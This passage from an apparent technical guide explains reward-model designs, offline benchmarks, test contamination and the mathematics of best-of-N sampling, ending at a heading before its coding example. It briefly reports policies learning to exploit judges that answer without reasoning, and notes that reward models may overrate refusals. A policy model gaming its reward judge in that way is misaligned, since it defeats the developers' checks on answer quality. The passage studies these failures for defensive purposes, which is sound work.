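One weakness of this design is that it needs a fixed list of attributes and ratings on each, which are scarcer than simple preferences. Scoring attributes separately doesn't remove bias either. While building the 2024 Skywork dataset, Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model above those from 70-billion-parameter ones. They considered this a bias and manually subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores. ArmoRM's ratings also determined the chosen and rejected answers in 73% of the final dataset, so any other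 bias it had could have passed into the first Skywork models.

Newer work extends these models in two ways. HelpSteer3, the successor to HelpSteer2, includes written critiques, which researchers use to train generative reward models. Wang, He and colleagues keep the attribute scores but replace the last part of the model with a small diffusion network, which turns random noise into a set of scores. Running the network repeatedly on the same answer gives a range of scores, which can cluster around two values instead of averaging out when readers disagree. The developer can use the average as the reward, or a lower value to be cautious. With the same training data and underlying language model, this design matched or beat ArmoRM on the researchers' tests.

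### Generative models that answer at once

Any chat model can act as a reward model if its input contains judging instructions, a prompt and one or two answers. In the simplest version, the model writes only its verdict, such as a number for a single answer, or "A" or "B" for a pair.

Liu, Yu and colleagues used scores from 0 to 9 in their experiments with small judges. Whole-number scores produce many ties, so they averaged the ten possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge assigns 60% to a 7, 30% to an 8 and 10% to a 5, the reward is 4.2 + 2.4 + 0.5, or 7.1.

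This design can work without training, and a developer can change the criteria by editing the instructions. Training usually helps, though. Liu, Yu and colleagues had a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, score about 164,000 answers, then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. They used the standard language-model loss, which penalises giving the correct next token a low probability. One pass through the data took about ten hours on eight A100 graphics processors (GPUs).

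Judging an answer takes little more compute than with a scalar model of the same size, because the model writes only a token or so. But it has to give its verdict without reasoning first. If a letter claims "eight years' experience" and lists jobs that add up to five, the model can't work through the sum before it answers. In the same experiments, policies learned to exploit judges of this kind.

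### Generative models that reason first

A reward model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict can check such details. DeepSeek-GRM and J1, both from 2025, do this in different ways.

Given a prompt and one or more answers, DeepSeek-GRM writes the principles that should apply to the request, then a critique of each answer, and finally a score from 1 to 10 for each. It is a pointwise model, although it can read several answers together. To train it, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, first sampled several judgements for each labelled example. They discarded the wrong judgements, along with examples on which every judgement was right, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. They then used reinforcement learning. When an example had several answers, the reward was 1 if the judgement gave the best answer the highest score, and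 −1 if it did not.

The algorithm for this second step was GRPO, which developers also use to train policies. It samples a group of outputs for the same input and compares each output's reward with the group's average. It then makes outputs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

J1 is mainly a pairwise model. It receives a prompt and two answers, writes its reasoning, and names the better answer. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained it on only 22,000 pairs, with no human preference labels. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the rejected answer had a wrong result. For 17,000 ordinary chat requests, a language model produced the rejected answer by altering the request and answering the altered version, which might give a fluent cover letter for the wrong job. The researchers therefore knew which answer should win, but the differences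 between two good answers are usually subtler than this.

To reduce position bias, J1 shows its judge each pair of answers in both orders and gives a reward only if both verdicts are right. A judge that always picks the first answer therefore earns nothing. J1 also trains a pointwise judge on the same pairs. This judge scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and earns a reward if the better answer gets the higher score, so its training needs no human scores.

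Judges that reason before scoring need much more compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote an average of 43 tokens, 200 tokens and 982 tokens before giving a score. The versions that reasoned longer agreed more with gpt-oss-120b. To train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers used 32 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for a reasoning judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,800 GPU-hours.

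Unlike a scalar model, a reasoning model can improve a score by judging the same answers repeatedly, because each attempt may apply different principles or notice different errors. DeepSeek-GRM can do this by voting, which means judging the answers 32 times and adding up the scores. Voting also makes ties less common, since the totals range from 32 to 320 instead of 1 to 10. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a scalar model of the same size to estimate which judgements were sound, and got better results by counting only the half it rated highest. With voting, their 27-billion-parameter model roughly matched a 671-billion-parameter version that judged once. But if each judgement took 1,000 tokens, the model would have to generate 32,000 tokens to score a one-page letter.

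The reasoning can also be wrong when the verdict is right. A guess between two answers is right half the time, so training that rewards only the verdict also reinforces the bad reasoning behind lucky guesses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs of answers. The rate of right verdicts with flawed critiques was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures may be too high, because a critique counted as flawed if it did not resemble the human one, so a valid point that the annotator had missed could count against the model. The researchers checked this measure on only 49 examples.

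Their remedy is to give a correct verdict extra reward when its critique makes the same main points as the human one. Human critiques are expensive, so Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used them for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs. From these, a helper model learned to list the points a good critique should cover. A second helper marks each point as correctly covered, missing or wrong. The critique's score is

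$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where *m* is the number of points correctly covered, *u* the number missing and *e* the number wrong. A critique with three correct points, one missing and one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. An error costs more than an omission, and only critiques that lead to the right verdict earn this extra reward. The method improved both models the researchers tried, on all seven of their benchmarks. The helpers are necessary only during training, so judging costs no more than before.

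### Rubrics and checklists

A rubric reward scores one answer against a list of criteria for its prompt. A language model reads the prompt and the answer and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The reward is usually the fraction of criteria the answer meets. For the cover letter, the criteria might be that it names the job, mentions bookkeeping experience, fits on one page and invents no qualifications. A letter that meets all of these except the page limit gets 0.75.

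This design needs no preference pairs, and an existing chat model can do the checking. Most of the work goes into writing the criteria. Experts can write them, but this is expensive for thousands of prompts, so developers often have a language model write a rubric for each prompt. Each criterion is checked separately, so ten criteria can mean ten calls to the checking model for every answer. A developer can put all the criteria into one call, but the model still has to give ten verdicts.

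Unnecessary criteria are a common problem in rubrics. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is "Canberra" and the rubric has one criterion for correctness and two for style. A wrong answer in the desired style meets two criteria and beats a plain "Canberra", which meets one. Weighting the criteria would help here, but someone would have to choose the weights for every prompt.

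Yang, Pan and colleagues test each proposed criterion with two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a language model writes an answer that meets the criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. This pair alone can be misleading, because removing the relevant content may damage an otherwise good answer. For the second pair, the model writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion, then edits it to comply. They keep the criterion only if a judge prefers the complying answer in both pairs.

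They also showed that it is hard to assess a rubric just by reading it. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. It was right 72%, 40% and 38% of the time when it compared the rubric texts, and 84%, 91% and 73% of the time when it compared answers written to satisfy each version.

The scale for each criterion matters too. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes a judge that grades research reports against a rubric, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. The middle mark often didn't match experts' preferences, so StepFun converted the three marks into two before using them as rewards.

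A rubric can also guide other designs. Liu, Yu and colleagues gave rubrics from gpt-oss-120b to a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately. The untrained judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 42 to 61, where 100 is perfect. A trained judge improved only from 88 to 90, presumably because it had already learned most of the criteria from its training examples.

### Turning pairwise verdicts into rewards

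GRPO needs a number for each answer in a group, but a pairwise model returns only the winner of each comparison. One way to get these numbers is to compare every answer with every other and use its share of wins as the reward:

$$r_i = \frac{\text{number of comparisons that answer } i \text{ wins}}{G - 1}$$

Here G is the number of answers in the group. Suppose the policy has written four cover letters, A, B, C and D. There are six pairs, and the reward model returns these verdicts:

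| Comparison | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C | B–D | C–D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | A | A | A | B | B | C |

A wins all three of its comparisons, B two, C one and D none, so their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. GRPO subtracts the average of 0.5, which leaves +0.5, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.5. The common version also divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes A and B more likely and C and D less likely.

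Pairwise verdicts don't always form a ranking. If D had beaten B, while B still beat C and C still beat D, each of the three would have one win and a reward of 0.33. The method can still assign rewards in such a cycle, but they don't distinguish between the three letters.

The average reward is always 0.5 because every comparison produces exactly one win, so the developer can't use it to tell whether the answers are improving. To track progress, Liu, Yu and colleagues also compared their policy's answers with GPT-4o's during training.

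Comparing every pair in a group of G answers takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, so doubling the size of a large group roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Judging each pair in both orders doubles it again. Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as with a pointwise one on the same hardware, and they did not attempt larger experiments with the pairwise judge.

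A knockout tournament needs fewer comparisons, G − 1, because each one eliminates one answer. With the verdicts above, A beats B and C beats D in the first round, and A beats C in the final. If the reward is the number of wins, A gets 2, C gets 1, and B and D get 0. But B is a better letter than C according to the same reward model, and it scored lower only because it faced A in the first round. Repeating the tournament with different draws reduces this problem but adds back some of the comparisons saved.

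The third method compares each answer with the same reference answer, which takes only G comparisons. *Step 3.5 Flash* describes one such reward model, which reasons about the policy's answer and a fixed reference, then outputs its confidence that the policy's answer is better. StepFun converts that confidence into a Bradley-Terry win rate, which becomes the reward. It lowers the confidence for long answers and gives no reward to answers with invented citations, overconfident claims or the wrong language.

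| Answers in the group | Pointwise scores | All pairs | Knockout | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 7 | 8 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 15 | 16 |

The choice of a fixed reference matters a great deal. If the reference is so good that all four letters lose, a reward model that outputs only the winner gives them all 0, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Using the reward model's confidence instead, as StepFun does, can still separate a narrow loss from a heavy one. A fixed-reference reward is also very similar to an automatic benchmark's win rate against a fixed opponent. It is therefore a natural choice for raising such a win rate, but the policy is also more likely to learn habits that work only on judges.

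### Matching the design to the policy, budget and task

When the policy is small, the reward model can easily use more compute than the policy does. An 8-billion-parameter judge that generates 1,000 tokens to evaluate a 300-token answer generates more than three times as many tokens as the 8-billion-parameter policy that produced it. A scalar model, or a generative one that gives its verdict without reasoning first, keeps the compute for judging low. The same reasoning judge adds proportionally much less compute when the policy has hundreds of billions of parameters.

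A developer with little money can start with a downloadable scalar model, because someone else has already paid for the data and training. Skywork V2's smallest version has only 0.6 billion parameters. If no existing reward model suits the task, the developer can write instructions for a chat model and have it answer immediately, or construct pairs with a known winner, as Whitehouse and colleagues did. If there is a little money for annotation, Skywork's tests suggest spending it on having people check a small set thoroughly rather than on collecting more unchecked labels.

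The choice of design depends partly on why a task is hard to check. If an answer contains many claims or steps, a reward model that reasons before scoring has the best chance of finding the faulty one, though it needs a search tool to look up facts it doesn't know. If experts can state what a good answer must contain, as they often can in medicine or law, a rubric puts that knowledge directly into the reward. Rubrics are less suitable for poems or jokes, where a list of criteria may not capture what makes one good. A scalar or pairwise model trained on human choices suits these tasks better, provided the choices come from people whose taste the developer wants to follow.

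A multi-attribute model is useful when the developer knows what might go wrong. If a policy's answers keep getting longer, the developer can reduce the weight on verbosity without retraining the reward model. With a single scalar score, the same correction requires new data or a separate length penalty.

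## Scoring a reward model on offline test sets

A developer who has chosen a design may still find dozens of downloadable reward models that fit it. The most direct way to compare them is to train a policy with each one and see which policy is best, but each training run is expensive. An offline test is cheaper because it doesn't involve running a policy. It uses a fixed set of prompts with answers that are already labeled, and the score is the share of prompts on which the reward model prefers the right answer. According to Malik and colleagues, an average 8-billion-parameter reward model completes RewardBench 2, one of the newer tests, in about eight minutes.

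### Prompts, labels and wrong answers

The builder of a test set first needs prompts, which are easy to take from an existing benchmark. Collecting new prompts from real users takes more work, but it keeps the test set separate from the benchmarks that developers later run on the policy.

Each prompt also needs a label for which response is better. People's votes reflect what people prefer, but they are noisy. A language model's judgments cost little to collect, but a reward model can score well on them by sharing that model's biases. A program that runs code or checks a result against an answer key is reliable, but only for requests that have a definite answer.

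Guessing scores 50% with one right and one wrong answer, and 25% with one right and three wrong. Extra wrong answers also make the test harder, because the reward model fails the prompt if it scores any of them above the right one. A model that ranks the right answer above each wrong one 80% of the time would pick the right one out of four only 51% of the time (0.8³) if its mistakes were independent. In practice they overlap, so the drop is usually smaller. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B, used as a judge on the safety and code parts of a test called RMB, scored 77.7% on pairs and 59.7% when there were several wrong answers.

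To compare tests with different chance levels, one can compute how far a score has moved from guessing towards perfection:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

An accuracy of 70% is 40% of the way with two answers and 60% of the way with four.

### RewardBench and RM-Bench

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, the first public test of reward models, in March 2024. It gives each prompt one chosen and one rejected answer, in four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that it has 2,985 prompts and that many of the pairs come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Other pairs compare working code with buggy code. Scores rose quickly, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes the test as nearly saturated. It is now useful mainly for comparisons with older work.

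Early tests often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could do well just by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao et al., 2024) mostly uses GPT-4o to write both answers and put a small error into one. In one example, the right answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

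RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each right version with each wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Normal" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which both answers have the same style. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the right answer is the more detailed or formatted one, and "hard" accuracy covers the three in which the wrong answer is more detailed or formatted. A reward model that scored answers only on style, favoring detail and formatting, would get 100% on easy comparisons, 50% on normal and 0% on hard.

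In 2024, the first 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model averaged 70.1% on RM-Bench but scored only 46.6% on the benchmark's hard comparisons, which is below chance. The model's 2025 successor averages 92.8%, so length and formatting now mislead reward models much less, at least in the form RM-Bench tests.

RM-Bench has only 129 chat prompts, and the wrong answers to those contain factual errors. It can't show whether a reward model would choose the better of two accurate cover letters.

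### RMB and Preference Proxy Evaluations

RMB comes closer to answering that question. It has 25,845 test cases from 49 kinds of everyday use, according to *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), and covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chat models. A language model decided which answers were better, so a high score on RMB partly reflects agreement with that model.

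Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first consists of 16,038 votes from Arena, cast by 6,120 people on answers from 20 chat models. The main measure is the share of votes, excluding ties, that the reward model predicts correctly. PPE also ranks the 20 chat models using the reward model's choices and compares this ranking with the one from the human votes. A reward model can get many individual votes wrong and still rank the chat models well, because errors that don't favour any one model tend to cancel out.

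Scores on the votes are low. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter V2 model based on Qwen3 gets 70.6%, and GPT-4o as a judge gets 67.7%. Some of the shortfall must come from disagreement between voters. Even Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so 70% on the votes may be a better result than 80% on a test with an answer key.

The second part of PPE has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all from the same chat model. The prompts come from five existing benchmarks, including MATH and IFEval, and automatic checks mark each answer right or wrong. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right, since such prompts are of little use for testing a reward model.

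Frick and colleagues then measure how often the reward model's top choice is right when it picks from pools of 1 to 32 answers. If accuracy rises to 60% with 10 answers and falls to 52% with 32, the larger pools contain wrong answers that the reward model overrates. They report both the peak and the final value. They also test the reward models on pairs of one right and one wrong answer. On these pairs, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward averaged 61% over the five benchmarks but got 49% on code, no better than guessing.

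### RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of them are unreleased requests from real users. Each prompt outside the Ties domain has one right answer and three wrong ones.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" |
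| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request the model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | They are wrong, while several other answers are equally right |

The labelling method depends on the domain. For factuality, Malik and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on the labels, which removed around 30% of them. For precise instruction following, a program checks whether each answer follows the given rule. The four answers to each prompt in this domain come from the same chat model, so that they differ little in general quality.

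Ties checks how a reward model treats equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would teach a policy to say "red" every time. The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" gets 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "brown" 1.0, the gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the reward model meets both conditions. If "red" gets 5.0 instead, the spread is 2.4 and the reward model fails the second condition.

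The overall score is the plain average of the six domains. A Ties prompt therefore counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt. These are some of the results from Malik and colleagues:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 74.1 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
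| Math | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 69.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 96.4 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 90.3 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| Mean of the six | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 76.5 | 76.5 |

Skywork's model leads overall but picks the wrong answer on a third of the precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points better at math but 18 points worse on Focus. Claude Opus 4 and INF-ORM have the same mean score, though Claude is almost 9 points better on factuality and 7 points worse on safety.

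The top score has moved little since then. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave the language model Qwen3.5-27B judging instructions, along with rubrics, checklists and tools it could open when needed. The model scored 85.0 on RewardBench 2, compared with 81.1 without them. It reached 86.0 with extra material prepared for individual prompts, but other reward models don't normally get such help. Neither table includes the strongest chat models of late 2026, which may do better.

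Some scores reported as "RewardBench 2" are not comparable with these. *VERA* (2026) scores Ties as an ordinary choice of one answer and does not use the score gaps. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves Ties out and uses 100 prompts from each of the other domains to develop its method. *CE-RM* (2026) reports no results for pairwise reward models because the format does not suit them.

### When the test shares prompts with the policy's benchmark

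RewardBench and RM-Bench both take chat prompts from AlpacaEval. If a developer picks the reward model that does best on those prompts and trains a policy with it, the policy's AlpacaEval win rate may overstate how much the policy has improved on other requests. PPE has a similar problem with MATH and IFEval. Its human votes come from Arena, which also supplied Arena-Hard's prompts, so a developer who uses both should check for duplicates. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty common benchmarks for chat models and made sure there was no overlap.

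Test prompts can also end up in a reward model's training data. *RewardBench* (2024) warned of this for models trained on AlpacaEval or MT-Bench data. Later that year, the RewardBench team told Liu, Zeng and colleagues that about 5,000 prompts in the first Skywork dataset might overlap with the benchmark's prompts. A language model had written those 5,000 prompts, and the team suspected that the test prompts were in that model's training data.

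The usual check is to search for runs of words that appear in both sets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues counted the RewardBench prompts that shared a run of more than seven words with a training prompt:

| Training set | RewardBench prompts with a match | Share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 27% |
| Skywork 80K, first version | 673 | 23% |
| Skywork 80K, cleaned version | 460 | 15% |
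| Nectar | 381 | 13% |

They removed the overlapping prompts from the main source and retrained both of their reward models. The RewardBench scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one, although removing contamination should have lowered them. They guess that many of the removed pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's. A shared prompt helps a reward model on the test only if the training data favour the same kind of answer as the test does.

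That is one case, and word matching misses a lot. For example, Lambert describes models trained on benchmark problems with only the numbers changed, which word matching can miss.

### Reward models tuned to the test

A reward model can overfit a test set without training on any of its prompts. If developers try many datasets and settings and keep whatever raises the RewardBench score, they will partly select for quirks of RewardBench.

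Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models in 2025 and found that models scoring over 90 on RewardBench did not reliably do better on seven newer tests than models scoring about 80. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 2024 scored 93.1 on RewardBench and 64.7 on RM-Bench. GPT-4o, which was not trained specifically as a reward model, scored lower on RewardBench (86.7) but higher on RM-Bench (73.1).

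Malik and colleagues found another sign that other developers may have tuned their reward models to the first version of RewardBench. They trained many reward models without tuning them to either version, and the rankings of these models on the two versions agreed more closely than the rankings of other developers' models did.

Even developers can't always tell whether a higher score is a real gain or overfitting. Liu, Zeng and colleagues raised their 2024 score to 96.8 by filtering the data further, but they held the new models back, partly because they didn't know which it was. RewardBench 2 has been public since 2025 and is open to the same kind of tuning.

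### Which test to run

The choice of test depends on what the reward model is for.

| Use | Test | Result to look at |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers | RewardBench 2 and PPE's correctness part | Accuracy with four answers, and whether the curve falls before 32 |
| Training a policy that might drift towards long, formatted answers | RM-Bench | Hard accuracy |
| Training on requests with many good answers | RewardBench 2 | Ties |
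| Pleasing the kind of people who vote on Arena | PPE's human votes | Accuracy on the relevant language and type of prompt |
| Avoiding needless refusals | RM-Bench | Accuracy on harmless requests that sound alarming |

The last row is there because the right answer in RewardBench 2's Safety domain is a full or partial refusal, so a reward model that scores refusals too highly could still do well on it. Specialised tests cover other needs, such as *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) for long answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs good answers, only one of which suits a particular user. The best reward model got no more than 75.9% in any of the three subject areas, though the standard set-up gives the reward models no information about the user.

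A sensible order is to check the reward model's training data, if public, for overlap with the test sets, then run two tests built in different ways, and then compare the candidates domain by domain. The results can rule out weak candidates, but they are better evidence of how a reward model will perform in best-of-N selection than in training.

The mean can hide a serious failure. *VERA* describes adapting an 8-billion-parameter judge with data that had no specific safety component. The adapted judge scored 50.4% on Safety in RewardBench 2, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary fine-tuned judge, but it scored higher in the other five domains. A 31-point loss in one domain lowers the mean by only about 5 points, and gains of just over 6 points in each of the others would cancel it. Such a judge would still reward a policy for harmful answers during training.

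A reward model's weakest domain is also the one to test further. Skywork's leading model is weakest on precise instructions, so IF-RewardBench, which tests how well a model ranks answers by how closely they follow instructions, is a useful further check. Chen and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.13 between the Skywork model's rankings and the correct ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation, compared with 0.51 for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer whose users often set word limits or ask for a particular format should therefore avoid that Skywork model or have a program check those rules separately.

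Scores on small domains are imprecise. With 160 prompts, a score of 66% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the 4-point gap between Skywork's model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on precise instructions could be chance. If a decision depends on a gap that small, the developer can label the policy's own answers to a few hundred more prompts from its real use.

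## Selecting answers with best-of-N sampling

The simplest way to use a reward model is to leave the policy as it is and choose among its answers. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x, y)$$

The policy has to sample its answers with some randomness, since N identical answers would leave nothing to choose from.

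### Cost and uses

For each prompt, best-of-N requires N answers from the policy and, with a scalar reward model, N scores. If N is 16 and a cover letter has 300 tokens, the policy generates 4,800 tokens to produce one 300-token letter for the user. It can generate the 16 letters in parallel, so compute increases much more than waiting time. A reward model that reasons for 1,000 tokens about each letter adds another 16,000 tokens. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, best-of-16 requires 12,880 answers and the same number of scores, although the benchmark judge still evaluates only 805 answers.

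A developer who uses best-of-N at answer time has to generate and score N answers for every request, whereas one who uses it to prepare training data does this only once per prompt. Frick and colleagues sampled 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, varying the randomness of the sampling to get more diverse answers. Nine reward models then scored the same 128,000 answers. For each reward model, the top-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen answer in a preference pair, and an answer from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one.

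Best-of-N is also a cheap trial of a reward model, because a developer can see what it selects without training anything. One pool of answers is enough to test many values of N. As Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, explain, the result depends only on how the reward model ranks the answers. In a pool of K answers, the one ranked j-th from the bottom wins a random draw of N with probability

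$$\binom{j-1}{N-1} \Big/ \binom{K}{N}$$

With four answers and N = 2, the probabilities of each answer being selected, from worst to best, are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the second-worst and best answers are correct, best-of-2 selects a correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a random pick.

### How far selection moves the policy

Best-of-N changes which answers users see, and KL divergence measures by how much. Let u be the share of the policy's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An answer at u wins only if the other N − 1 all score lower, which makes it N·u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over the selected answers. Since log u averages −1/N for those answers,

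$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

For N = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural).

The formula is exact only if the policy almost never writes the same answer twice. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as an upper bound when answers can repeat, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true divergence levels off while the formula's value keeps rising. Suppose the policy writes the answer that the reward model scores highest half the time. Selection can at most double that answer's probability, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Frick and colleagues found such repetition in code, where some models' 32 programs were almost identical until the researchers asked for comments explaining each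 part.

The ratio N·u^(N−1) is never greater than N, so best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely. Training has no such limit, which helps explain a result in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested several reward models on 500 prompts, with Llama 3.2 1B as the policy and a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, as the gold judge. Three did about equally well in best-of-N, but two of those three soon made the policy worse when used to train it with PPO. A good best-of-N result is therefore only a first check on a reward model intended for training.

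### The expected gain

How much better the selected answer is depends on how closely scores follow true quality. Let S be the score and Q the true quality of the policy's answers to one prompt, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

$$Q = \rho S + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of S. It represents everything about quality that the reward model misses. Best-of-N selects on S alone, so the selected answer's Z still averages 0, while its S is the highest of N standard normal draws. The expected gain is therefore

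$$\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{selected}}] = \rho \cdot \mathbb{E}[\max(S_1,\dots,S_N)]$$

The expected maximum of 16 independent standard normals is 1.77. If reward-model scores have a correlation of 0.6 with answer quality, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06, standard deviations better than a random one.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | Expected highest score | Expected gain at ρ = 0.6 |
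|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.07 | 1.24 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 1.41 |

Each doubling of N doubles the compute but adds a smaller gain than the last. Going from 1 answer to 2 adds 0.34 standard deviations, and going from 16 to 32 adds 0.18. A better reward model helps at every N. With 16 answers, raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.7 gives about the same gain as doubling the number of answers to 32. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) found that best-of-N worked better with reward models whose rankings were closer to the gold judge's.

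The gain can also be expressed as a win rate. Under the same assumptions, and with a judge that always recognised the better answer, the answer the reward model picks from 16 would beat a new single answer from the same policy about 79% of the time. With a perfect reward model, the picked answer would win 16/17 of the time, or 94%. Real judges make mistakes, which pulls both figures towards 50%.

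### Why real curves can turn down

In the normal case, an answer with score S has an expected quality of ρS, so if ρ is positive, a larger N always helps. Gui and colleagues prove that average quality can fall as N grows only if, somewhere in the ranking, a higher score goes with lower expected quality. The top of the ranking matters most, because at N = 64 almost half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of scores.

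Rare, very large scoring errors can cause this. If quality has an upper limit but errors can be enormous, an extreme score is more likely to come from such an error than from an excellent answer. Gui and colleagues simulated this with several error distributions and N up to 512. With normal errors, quality never fell. With the four most error-prone distributions, quality peaked and then fell at all six correlations they tried. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it smaller but didn't prevent it.

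Even normal errors can cause a decline if they are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose right answers have the higher average score (μ_c against μ_w), but wrong answers' scores vary more (σ_w against σ_c). The highest of N normal scores lies very roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. With few answers, the higher average decides which kind wins. With many, the larger spread does. Let k be the gap between the averages divided by the gap between the spreads. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at about

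$$N^* = e^{k^2/2}, \qquad k = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

If right answers score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, N* is e², or about 7. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.3 instead, N* is about 260, and a developer who never samples more than 32 answers would not notice the problem. The formula gives only the rough scale of N* because it ignores how common right answers are.

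Yano and colleagues checked this pattern with six recent reward models, including four from Skywork V2, on 10,000 answers to each of many mathematics and coding problems. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more.

High accuracy on pairs doesn't rule out such a decline. Pairwise accuracy determines whether best-of-2 beats a random answer, which happens when right answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time. With larger N, the result depends on the few highest-scoring answers, which hardly affect the average accuracy over all pairs. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, the reward model ranked 83% of pairs correctly and quality still fell.

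### A coding example

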